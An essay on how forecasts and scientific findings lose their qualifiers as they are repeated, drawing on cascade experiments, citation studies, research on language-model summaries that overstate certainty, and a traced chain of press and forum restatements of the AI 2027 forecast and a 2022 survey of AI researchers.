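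People in the urn game who stick to their own evidence often lose money, but their guesses give later players more information. Suppose everyone requires odds of more than 2:1 before following others, and everyone knows this. A cascade then needs a lead of three guesses for one urn. Among rational players who trust their own ball when the odds are even, it needs a lead of only two. The larger lead reduces the chance that the queue settles on the wrong urn from 20% to 11%. Someone who draws a dark ball and guesses "B" when the odds are 2:1 for urn A will be wrong two times in three, but the next person can infer from the guess which ball was drawn.

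In practice people don't all use the same threshold, so some will break away even after a cascade has begun, and the next person can learn from their choice. The next person can also learn a little when somebody stays with the crowd, because that person might have left. Evidence therefore keeps accumulating after the point where it would stop in the simple model, and in laboratory games with longer queues, cascades do break and correct themselves.

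Laboratory participants often stick with their own evidence when other people's choices slightly outweigh it, even when they know precisely how good the other people's evidence is and lose money as a result. This counts against using a simple cascade to explain agreement on AI timelines, because that explanation assumes a researcher with some evidence for a later date would set it aside in the same situation. Researchers who have spent months on an argument may be even more reluctant to do so, although that is a guess.

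Expertise and experience evidently aren't enough to prevent wrong cascades. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which some financial professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own evidence.

### How reluctant followers can still double count

Weizsäcker's finding that people are too stubborn is compatible with the illusion of consensus, even though the consensus experiments suggest that people are too easily impressed. These are separate mistakes, and someone can make both by giving too little weight to each report and failing to notice that several reports are copies.

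In the earlier example, a source's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, enough to move a listener from even odds to 75%. A stubborn listener who gives other people's evidence half its proper weight, by taking the square root of the ratio, reaches only 63%. But if five people repeat that evidence and the listener treats them as independent, he counts the halved weight five times and reaches odds of 15.6:1, or 94%, when the right answer is still 75%.

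| Reports of the same evidence | Correct belief | Stubborn listener who counts every copy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 63% |
| Two | 75% | 75% |
| Five | 75% | 94% |

A listener like this would seem independent-minded in an experiment with one or two reports but gullible on a busy forum. The crop experiments suggest that real readers eventually stop adding weight for further copies, so the last row probably overstates the effect of copies when the shared source is easy to see. It is more realistic when the reports don't show where they came from.

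The two results may also apply to different people. Weizsäcker's participants had all seen some evidence themselves, whereas people who read about Japan's economy had almost none. In AI safety, a forecaster who has built a model is more like Weizsäcker's participants. A newcomer or a grant-maker from another field is more like the newspaper reader, with little evidence of their own to weigh against other people's views. Copied agreement could therefore sway the people who use forecasts even if most of the people who produce them resist it.

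Stubbornness also helps a group only if the evidence people defend is their own. Participants in the urn games knew which ball they had drawn. A forecaster who absorbed "2030" from colleagues and now mistakes it for an independent impression would give it the extra weight that people give to their own evidence. The forecaster would be slow to follow colleagues who had since moved to a different date, and anyone who noticed this reluctance would mistake the copied date for a sign of private evidence.

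## Citation studies: how tentative findings hardened into facts

The participants in those experiments spent a few minutes on claims that mostly meant little to them. Scientists writing journal articles have months to check their sources, reviewers who may object, and a reference list that lets any reader trace a claim to its origin. If claims lose their qualifiers even in journals, it is more plausible that they also lose them on forums and in talks.

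The best-documented case opened LessWrong's 2019 series on cascades. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examines a belief about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists held that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures these patients' muscle fibres. The belief guided research and treatment trials.

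Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the medical database PubMed for every English-language paper that might link muscle disease to β amyloid or the molecules it comes from. The search found 766 papers, of which 242 made statements about the claim. Greenberg recorded each statement and its references, and noted whether the paper reported patient data, reported experiments on animals or cells, or reviewed other people's work. The papers cited one another 675 times on this subject, and 636 of those citations supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with patient data.

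### Four papers that everyone cited and six that almost nobody did

Greenberg compared citations to ten papers with patient data. Four supported the claim, all from the same laboratory. Two of the four probably reported mostly the same data, and none reported how many muscle fibres were affected.

The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Two more came from the laboratory that produced the supportive papers. It had found some of the same molecules in regenerating muscle in other diseases.

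The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. The laboratory's own critical results were cited no more often than anyone else's, so writers were apparently not just avoiding a rival group. The laboratory's researchers never cited one of their own critical papers, although they cited other patient data on β amyloid 104 times.

Most writers probably never saw the critical results, because no review article mentioned them. Greenberg counted citation paths, chains in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Of the roughly 220,000 paths that supported the claim, 95% ran through four reviews by one research group, and none of those reviews contained new data. The number of paths exaggerates how widely people believed the claim, since a paper that cites ten reviews adds at least 40 paths if each review cites four data papers. But the paths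 show how a reader could find support in dozens of articles that all led back to one laboratory.

Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade. It fits the strict model poorly. In that model, even a weak public report can end a cascade, but six published papers with contrary evidence did not end this one, because the people repeating the claim rarely cited them. Greenberg points out that scientists can keep writing about a positive finding, but have little more to say about something they failed to find. The equivalent in AI forecasting would be a published argument for long timelines that few people link to.

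Greenberg did no experiments on whether β amyloid injures muscle, so the study leaves open whether the belief was true.

### How a hypothesis became a reason for funding

The critical papers had dropped out of the discussion, and a related claim lost its qualifiers. The claim was that β amyloid builds up early in the disease, before other abnormalities appear. Greenberg found it in 27 papers, sometimes as a hypothesis, sometimes as likely and sometimes as a fact. One paper stated that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the statement that such deposits precede other damage. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation, the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. Of the 37 citations given in support of early build-up, nine led to papers that contained nothing about timing.

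Writers also cited contrary results as if they supported the claim. One group had found no β amyloid or its parent protein in three of five patients, and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation.

Greenberg then asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 grant proposals it had funded and received nine. Eight contained biased citation or invented support. Of their 23 citations to patient data, only one acknowledged evidence against the claim. In one proposal, researchers stated the early build-up as fact and wrote that it justified their "focused investigation" of β amyloid. They cited two papers, one that had called the build-up a hypothesis and one that had called it likely.

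This closely resembles the invented grant application about AI research, where a conditional forecast becomes the reason a project is urgent. Greenberg notes that applicants have an incentive to write this way because funders want a strong hypothesis based on current literature. But all nine proposals had won funding, and he did not compare them with rejected ones, so it is unclear whether the distortions helped.

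*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar citation network around an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Researchers who published 51 follow-up studies of the operation cited one another heavily, but an article questioning whether it worked received only two citations. Researchers seldom trace hundreds of citations for a claim nobody doubts, so these cases show that the pattern can occur among experts, but not how often.

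### How often ordinary citations are wrong

Estimating the base rate of citation errors requires checking citations that were not selected because they looked suspicious. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies in which researchers compared about 32,000 statements in medical publications with the sources cited for them.

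| Type of error | Share of citations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16.9% | 14.1% to 20.0% |
| Major error, where the source doesn't support the statement | 8.0% | 6.4% to 10.0% |
| Minor error, such as a slightly wrong number | 7.8% | 5.7% to 10.5% |
| Citing a source that only quotes the original | 5.3% | 3.3% to 8.5% |

The error rate has not fallen since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis by the same pair, gave a higher rate of 25.4% because they counted citations differently. The new method gives 17.0% for the older studies.

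About one citation in twelve fails to support its statement. In Greenberg's case, 24% of the citations for the early build-up were to papers that didn't discuss it, about three times the average for major errors. Individual studies vary widely, though, and 24% is within the 2% to 26% range that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new study to find. Even at the average rate, a chain of five restatements has a 34% chance of containing at least one serious misrepresentation.

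These rates don't measure the suspected pattern directly. Someone who checks citations may count a change from "may precede" to "precedes" as a minor error or miss it, and Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that subtle shifts in meaning are hard to classify as simply right or wrong. They also didn't study which papers writers leave out, the largest distortion in Greenberg's case, so their rates miss writers who quote every source correctly but cite only one side.

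### Summaries written by machines

People increasingly learn about papers, forum posts and reports from summaries by language models, which can drop qualifiers. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models produced from scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned conclusions about a particular group of patients into general statements, past-tense findings into present-tense ones, or descriptions into recommendations.

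In one case, researchers concluded that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model summarised this by calling dulaglutide an effective and safe option for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the doses and the period, which are conditions under which the result holds.

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Because this is a ratio of odds, broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common in the models' summaries. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, 55% of the models' would have.

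Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 40 of the summaries by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 of those by ChatGPT-4o and 89 of those by LLaMA 3.3. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies usually increased the number. DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The test is strict, because it counts a change from "did not result in" to "does not increase" as a broader claim, and many readers would consider that change harmless.

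Newer models still change how certain a text sounds, but not always in the same direction. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to paraphrase scientific findings, rewrite them as news, or rephrase sentences from chest X-ray reports. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. The table gives results for the largest models from three companies.

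| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-ray reports: more certain | X-ray reports: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

GPT-5.4 made scientific findings sound less certain about twice as often as it made them sound more certain. Among the smaller models that Belem and colleagues tested most fully, increases in certainty were usually more common than decreases. Human journalists had changed the certainty of 24% of the same findings, in one direction or the other, but they had not received the same instructions as the models, so the comparison is rough.

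Models preserved doctors' hedges less well when condensing or simplifying whole documents. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical texts. When a model kept a diagnosis, it kept the original level of certainty less than half the time, and it turned the diagnosis into a plain assertion about two times in five. Explicit instructions to keep uncertain statements uncertain helped, but the best result was only 63%. These figures don't measure hedging alone, because about a third of the expressions Du and colleagues tracked were firm denials such as "no evidence of".

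Repeated rewriting can make the loss worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from X-ray reports, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, however, most of the change came in the first round. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that when AI agents passed on rules they had worked out, most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. This loss disappeared when each summary drew on the original record. Readers may not notice the loss, though. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people found texts more credible after 100 retellings by AI systems, although the facts had deteriorated.

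Sometimes the source itself lacks the qualifier. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in papers evaluating AI present a finding about particular models as a claim about AI in general. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" held steady. Writing with AI could explain this, but so could changes in what researchers study or how they compete for attention.

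### A scheme for coding restatements

Greenberg's method can be reduced to recording five things about each restatement of a claim: the source it relies on, its wording, whether it keeps the qualifier, whether it adds new evidence, and whether anyone corrects it. The table records these for the chain that ended in the grant proposal.

| Document | Source for the claim | Wording | Qualifier | New evidence | Correction |
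|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, 1995 | Start of the chain | Early build-up is a hypothesis | Present | None | None reported |
| Paper on an animal or cell model | The 1995 review | Early build-up is likely | Weakened | None from patients | None reported |
| Grant proposal | Both earlier papers | Build-up "is an early event" | Lost | None cited | None reported |

Each writer strengthened the claim by only one step, so comparing each document with the one before would show two modest changes. Together, those changes led the proposal to present the 1995 review's hypothesis as a fact. Coders should therefore compare each restatement with both its immediate source and the original. The applicants had cited the review directly, so access to the original was not enough to preserve its wording. Their two references also looked like separate support, although the second paper relied on the first.

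The column for new evidence prevents false accusations of overstatement. If somebody had shown between 1995 and the proposal that β amyloid does appear first, dropping the qualifier would have been correct. The column matters even more for AI timelines, because new results arrive every month and may give a forecaster good reason to restate an old claim more firmly.

Coders also need to record qualifiers that the citing writer adds. Otherwise a writer like GPT-5.4, which often made findings sound less certain, would seem only to have kept the source's qualifiers. Coders should start from the body of the source because the abstract may already omit a condition.

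Judging how certain a text sounds is difficult. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts expressed more certainty, agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who check whether a source supports a statement agree much better, averaging 0.73 on a similar scale in the studies that Baethge and Jergas collected. It is therefore safer to check whether a restatement keeps a particular "if", probability or date range than to rate how confident it sounds. It is also safer to have two people code each restatement separately.

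A chain contains only documents somebody cited. The six critical papers on β amyloid are not in the table, and coding a hundred such chains might never reveal them. Finding them required searching for everything published on the claim, including work its supporters had ignored.

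## Tracing AI timeline claims from source to restatement

The coding scheme from the β-amyloid case also works for AI timelines, although podcasts and newspaper articles have no reference lists, and it is often hard to tell what a writer had read. The best-documented chain starts with *AI 2027*, whose writers kept a dated history of their forecasts and objected publicly when they thought others had misreported them.

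### A date that outlived the forecast behind it

The 2027 date first changed meaning within the team, before publication. According to the AI Futures Project, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the team started the first draft in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, his median moved to 2028. Moving the nearly finished month-by-month story would have taken a lot of work, so the team left it in 2027. That was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, but this was a weaker claim than calling it his median. Lifland's median was never as early as 2027, and by publication it was 2031.

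The team mentioned its later medians in the scenario's first footnote. Readers who didn't open the footnote saw a year in the title, the words "best guess" near the top, and a story that dated every event.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, discussed the qualifier at much greater length in a launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast, answered "Sort of no", and gave Kokotajlo's median and mode separately. He then suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

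The paragraph just before this one is much blunter. In it, coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028, and only the "we think" at the start marks this as a forecast. Someone who copied only that paragraph would have quoted a co-author accurately but misled people about what the team believed.

One of the scenario's charts lacked a needed qualifier from the start. It showed a steep rise in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Lifland later explained that the curve roughly matched events in the story and was not a central output of the team's timelines model, and he accepted that the team should have labelled it more clearly. New AI models then landed right on the curve, but they would have landed slightly above the central forecast, so the missing label made progress look a little less surprising than it was.

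### How forum readers and critics retold it

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Manuel linked to the scenario, called it "a plausible AGI risk scenario" and asked readers how plausible they found its timeline. A LessWrong writer noted that crowd forecasts on two prediction sites were lopsided in the same way, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031. Both writers kept the idea that 2027 was possible, and the second also distinguished the most likely year from the median.

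Some hostile readers were just as careful. A critic who writes as titotal read the code for the timelines model as well as the story, which few people who mention *AI 2027* have probably done. Titotal published a very long attack on the model, and stated near the beginning that 2027 was not the median year of anyone on the team. Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical objections.

One forum reader, checking the scenario against events, wrote that the team had repeatedly described it as faster than the team's mode. A team member replied that it was faster than their median but close to most of their modes. The reader's mistake was the opposite of the suspected one, because it made the forecasters sound more cautious than they were. The correction appeared directly below the error, where later readers would see it.

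Podcast interviewers can ask for a missing qualifier. On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked whether readers should take the scenario as plausible, most likely or the median outcome. Lifland answered that the whole team had seen 2027 as the most likely year or close to it, but had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems develop in the story.

Lifland also thought the name had led many people to focus on the date more than the team had expected. Some focused on 2027 exactly, while others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median. In a later forum discussion, one commenter complained that readers always ignore caveats. Another replied that the uncertainty would have been harder to ignore if the title had been "AI 2027-2047".

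### What the press did with the date in 2025

The first major newspaper account did not distinguish between mode and median. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reprints a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, who wrote that the team "expect" AI to surpass human intelligence within two to three years. That was roughly right for Kokotajlo, whose median was 2028, but wrong for Lifland.

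Roose had good grounds for the wording, because Kokotajlo had said in an interview that the team predicted AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Kokotajlo later recalled having also told Roose that the medians were later. If so, Roose had heard the qualification and the column left it out. Anybody coding this step by comparing the column with the scenario's footnote would blame Roose for the unqualified claim, although Kokotajlo had made it himself. Roose did keep another condition, reporting that AI would become a superhuman coder in early 2027 "if current trends hold".

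In *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the host of a New York Times Opinion podcast introduced Kokotajlo as co-author of a forecast that "within just a few short years, we might" be living under oligarchs or dead. The host kept the forecast's uncertainty but omitted its year, then expressed doubt that the danger was so immediate. A listener would have come away with a rough but fairly accurate idea of the claim.

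Several Chinese-language pieces from the same week described the report as 76 pages long, although it has 71. This looks like copying, since separate readers are unlikely to have made the same mistake, though an early version of the file may have had more pages. Most of the writers also linked to the English original, so they could have checked the length.

Writers who copied details from others didn't always overstate the forecast. An article on two large Chinese platforms gave the wrong page count in a headline announcing that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027. Two days later a small blog repeated the page count, apparently copied from someone else, under a more cautious headline that AI "may" surpass humans by 2027.

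The article on the large platforms may also have shortened a second claim. Roose had reported that Kokotajlo saw a 70% chance that AI would "destroy or catastrophically harm humanity". An English account of the Chinese article gives this as a 70% chance of destroying humanity, which applies the same number to a narrower and worse outcome. The person who summarised the article in English may instead have dropped the reference to catastrophic harm.

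### How 2027 turned into 2034

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. He gave the new forecast as around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty, and added that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when it published the scenario. On 22 November the team added a note about its mode and medians to the scenario's introduction, "to prevent misunderstandings".

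The Marketing AI Institute, which writes for business readers, reported the change by saying that the project had predicted AGI "could arrive in two years", then wrote, "The new consensus? It will arrive around 2030." It kept "could" for the old forecast but used "will" for the new one. It was also wrong to call the new date a consensus, since the date was Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median that month was 2035. The Institute did add in the next lines that Kokotajlo was very uncertain.

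At the end of December, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers covered it as a postponement of doom. In its January correction, the project sorted their mistakes into three kinds. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team was confident about 2027. The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the mode of the old forecast with the new model's output. The same four also treated that output as Kokotajlo's view, although the website was showing results from Lifland's settings.

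The table compares the group's medians with the change newspapers reported. Where the group gave only a year, the calculation uses the middle of that year, as the group's graph does.

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | End of 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | Start of 2035 | About 3½ years |
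| Newspaper version | 2027, the most likely year | 2034, a model output for superintelligence | 7 years |

More than half of the seven-year delay is therefore an artefact of changing the statistic, the forecaster and, in some versions, the milestone between the first date and the second.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* shows how this can happen even when a reporter keeps the original qualifier. The article correctly described 2027 as the most likely year and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 all along. It then reported "about a three-year delay" and a revised date of 2034 for superintelligence, which the scenario had placed in 2027. That is a seven-year difference, so the two figures can't describe the same change, but a reader would have to do the subtraction to notice.

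The headline on that article is the clearest example in this chain of a dropped condition. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told the newspaper that AI could be the last technology humanity builds "if we don't figure out alignment" and how to make the system safe. The headline includes "could" but omits the condition. It also links his warning to the "doom timeline", although Barez disagreed with that timeline and described how far away the danger is as an open question.

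The four newspapers could each have misread the same default display on the same website, so their shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying than they would normally be. A label beside the graph identified the settings as Lifland's, but reporters may have assumed they were Kokotajlo's because he is the better-known forecaster. A shared mistake is good evidence of copying only when the original gives no reason to make it. The wrong page count is therefore stronger evidence of copying than the wrong forecaster.

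Inc's account departed furthest from the source. In *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, Sheridan (2026) wrote that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and humanity dies in 2030 in only one of the two endings. The team wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming too confident. Lifland thought that even if events followed the scenario, a misaligned AI would be less than 50% likely to kill everyone.

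Yet Sheridan kept a qualifier elsewhere in the same short article. He reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and then quoted Altman's admission, "We may totally fail at this goal." Altman had stated his doubt in a short sentence that a journalist could quote in full, whereas *AI 2027* gave its medians in a footnote.

Headlines also often changed the subject of the forecast. The team forecast when AI would gain capabilities such as automated coding. The Guardian's headline concerned AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) turned a forecast of AI capabilities into one of when people will die. Someone who checked only whether the headlines kept the forecast year would miss this change.

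### A correction that few people repeated

The scenario's introduction already included the November 2025 note when the newspapers made these mistakes. In January the AI Futures Project published its longer correction, which named the outlets and gave the project's past medians with dates. It conceded that the distinction between mode and median was "tricky", since it had not reported its old medians or new mode prominently. It also changed the default display on its website to Kokotajlo's settings. The team wrote to each publication's contact address, and only one replied, denying that its article contained an error.

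The error persisted after the correction. More than eight months later, on 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved a "median AGI timeline" from 2027 to 2034 that January. Both dates are wrong as medians. The newspapers had left readers to assume that the two figures were comparable, whereas Voss labelled them as the same statistic. Voss's text also contradicts its headline about AGI by giving 2034 as the date for superintelligence.

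The story was also out of date. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts were getting shorter again. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an automated coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The postponement that a reader learned of in October was smaller than stated, and the forecasters had since partly reversed it.

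Corrections worked well in the laboratory experiments on repetition, where everyone who read a falsehood also read the correction. Newspaper readers may not have seen the January post, which reached followers of a forecasting blog. Those followers were probably the least likely to have been misled by the Daily Mirror.

The table codes the main restatements of *AI 2027*.

| Restatement | Setting | Decisive wording | What happened to the qualifier |
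|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, April 2025 | Community | "Sort of no" | Kept, with mode and median separate |
| Manuel | Community | "plausible" | Kept in general terms |
| The Star, April 2025 | Press | The team "expect" it in two to three years | Mode and median merged |
| The New York Times | Press | "we might" | Kept, without a year |
| Marketing AI Institute | Trade press | "It will arrive around 2030" | Kept for the old date, weakened for the new one |
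| The Independent | Press | 2027 as "the most likely year" | Kept, then compared with a different statistic |
| Sheridan, January 2026 | Press | "would happen in April 2027" | Lost, with the date and event changed |
| Voss, October 2026 | Website | "median AGI timeline" | Lost, after the correction |

On this evidence, the qualifier survived better inside the community than in the press. That counts somewhat against the suspicion that AI safety people drop the conditions when they repeat one another's claims. The loss in the press is more worrying for officials and grant-makers who learn about forecasts from newspapers. According to Sheridan, the US vice president, JD Vance, has reportedly read *AI 2027*, so he at least seems to have gone to the scenario itself.

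### Who chose the examples

These restatements are not a random sample. The AI Futures Project named the articles it objected to and had no reason to list the accurate ones, so press coverage was probably better than it looks here. The community examples are biased in the other direction, because they come from a co-author, an enthusiast who copied the website's summary and a critic who had studied the code, all of whom knew the material unusually well. The sample also leaves out casual conversation, such as someone saying "AGI in 2027" over lunch, because no one recorded it.

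There are also few examples. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first weeks, and the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. A handful of restatements from that audience can show that a certain kind of distortion happens, and sometimes how, but not how often or whether forums actually distort claims less than newspapers do.

A random sample could show how often people who repeat the claim keep its qualifier. A researcher might draw 200 forum posts and 200 news articles that mention the scenario and have two people separately record whether each writer presents 2027 as a possibility, a most likely year or a firm prediction. With 200 items of each kind, the estimated share that kept the qualifier would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. To find out what readers believed afterwards, the researcher would have to ask them.

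### A proviso outside the bold type

The AI Futures Project's post of 10 November 2026 shows a claim early in its spread. The full title of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes the prediction "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They add in brackets that the forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

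The bold type in this sentence ends just before the bracket. The post's opening paragraph also leaves a condition out of the bold, where they discuss an estimate by the testing organisation METR of how much faster AI research is now moving. "If they're right" is in ordinary type, and the bold begins with the conclusion that AI is speeding up progress five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Someone who skims only the bold text reads both conclusions without their conditions.

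The title is also broader than the forecast. Lifland and colleagues think the superhuman researcher is likely to arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of that year range from 35% to 65%, so some of them think it probably won't. They also warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, although they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions.

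The proviso about a slowdown matters more than most, because Lifland and colleagues want one. They argue that a superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 would make it extremely urgent to pause or slow development, ideally across the whole industry. Their forecast describes what they expect if nobody takes this advice. Without the proviso, readers could take it as a prediction that 2027 will bring an intelligence explosion whatever anyone does, which would weaken the case for trying to prevent it.

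Omitting the proviso "without a slowdown" can make a restatement false. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 47.5%, so "likely in 2027" is accurate only with the proviso.

Within the community, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covered the post eight days later in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He opened by linking to it as one of two prominent reactions to METR's report, but gave neither a date nor the proviso. The title is urgent, but in the opening he also told readers that many people were revising their timelines in response to one report. Readers who noticed this would know not to count each new forecast as separate evidence. Lifland and colleagues had been equally open about this, calling the METR report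 their biggest single source.

Mowshowitz also kept some of the doubt in other people's claims. The opening attributes the prediction of a "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months" to Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, and the list of contents labels the same prediction "Takeover Risk". The list also has an entry for sceptics and another called "Time Until What?", a question that would have helped most of the newspapers covering *AI 2027*.

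The press example, Croxton's (2026) *‘I was seriously wrong’*, appeared in Defense One a day later, under a headline that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The "may" and the "as soon as" make this weaker than the AI Futures Project's title. The headline also doesn't mention a slowdown, and it refers to superintelligence where Lifland and colleagues refer to a superhuman researcher. Since it mentions only "experts", it may not be a restatement of their post.

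Neither Mowshowitz's opening nor Croxton's headline includes the condition. This is weak evidence that the condition was lost in restatement, because openings and headlines have little room for conditions and readers may find them further down. It does suggest that forecasters who want others to repeat a condition should put it in the title. "The Intelligence Explosion Will Probably Start in 2027 Unless We Slow Down" is no longer than the original title.

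### A funder's 10%

Grant rationales matter especially for the suspected pattern because they use forecasts to justify funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, said it saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. By "transformative" it meant AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, gave this view as a reason to prioritise the subject.

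A restatement from 2021 kept the 2016 estimate intact. The AI Futures Project's history records that Lifland's timelines were then roughly similar to Karnofsky's, and quotes the figures as more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The 2036 date is 20 years after 2016, but it was only 15 years away in 2021. Anyone who repeated "10% within 20 years" in 2021 would have inadvertently moved the date to 2041.

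These two statements are not enough to count as a grant-rationale chain, because both give a general view of the future rather than the reason for a particular grant. To find out whether the funder's grant rationales kept the 10% figure, a researcher would need to read its grant pages in order and compare the reason given for each award with the 2016 statement. The grant proposals on β amyloid were so revealing because they contained the claim, its citations and the request for money in one document.

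The 2021 figures do show how an onlooker could misread such a funder. A 10% chance of something enormous can justify a large grant, so the grant is weak evidence of when the funder expects it to happen. In 2021, Karnofsky gave even odds of transformative AI by 2060, so an applicant who inferred from the funding that Open Philanthropy expected it by 2036 would have been 24 years too early.

### "Half of AI researchers"

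The most widely repeated number about AI risk is an estimate of how dangerous researchers think AI is, with no date attached. In 2022 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, a response rate of about 17%. It asked only some of the respondents how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer among the 162 who responded to that question was 10%.

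In March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the harms of technology, cited the result in a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They said that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. They kept the 10% and the cause but left out the alternative to extinction, a permanent loss of power. They also presented half of 162 survey answers as the view of half of all AI researchers.

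Later that month, the same two speakers wrote a newspaper essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They restored the loss of power alongside extinction, but they attributed the view to half of more than 700 researchers and dropped the mention of control, referring to future AI systems in general. AI Impacts had asked a different group of respondents a question much like this broader version, and their median answer was 5%, so at least half of them had answered 5% or less. The essay's "half" was close to the result of another question, about AI's overall long-run effect, on which 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

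Critics of the talk often pointed out that only 162 people answered the question. The small sample is less of a problem than it seems, because AI Impacts chose at random who got which question. With 162 answers, chance alone would move a result of 50% by about eight points in either direction. Nonresponse is a bigger source of uncertainty, since more than four in five of the people contacted never replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. The wording matters too. The question about loss of control got a higher median than the question about AI causing such a catastrophe in any way, even though loss of control is only one of those ways and so can't be more likely than all of them together.

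AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 and received 2,778 responses. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The median answer to the question about losing control was again 10%, this time from several hundred people. The speakers' "half" was accurate for respondents to that question but too high for the broader wordings.

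## Surveys and forecast records: how independent are AI safety timelines?

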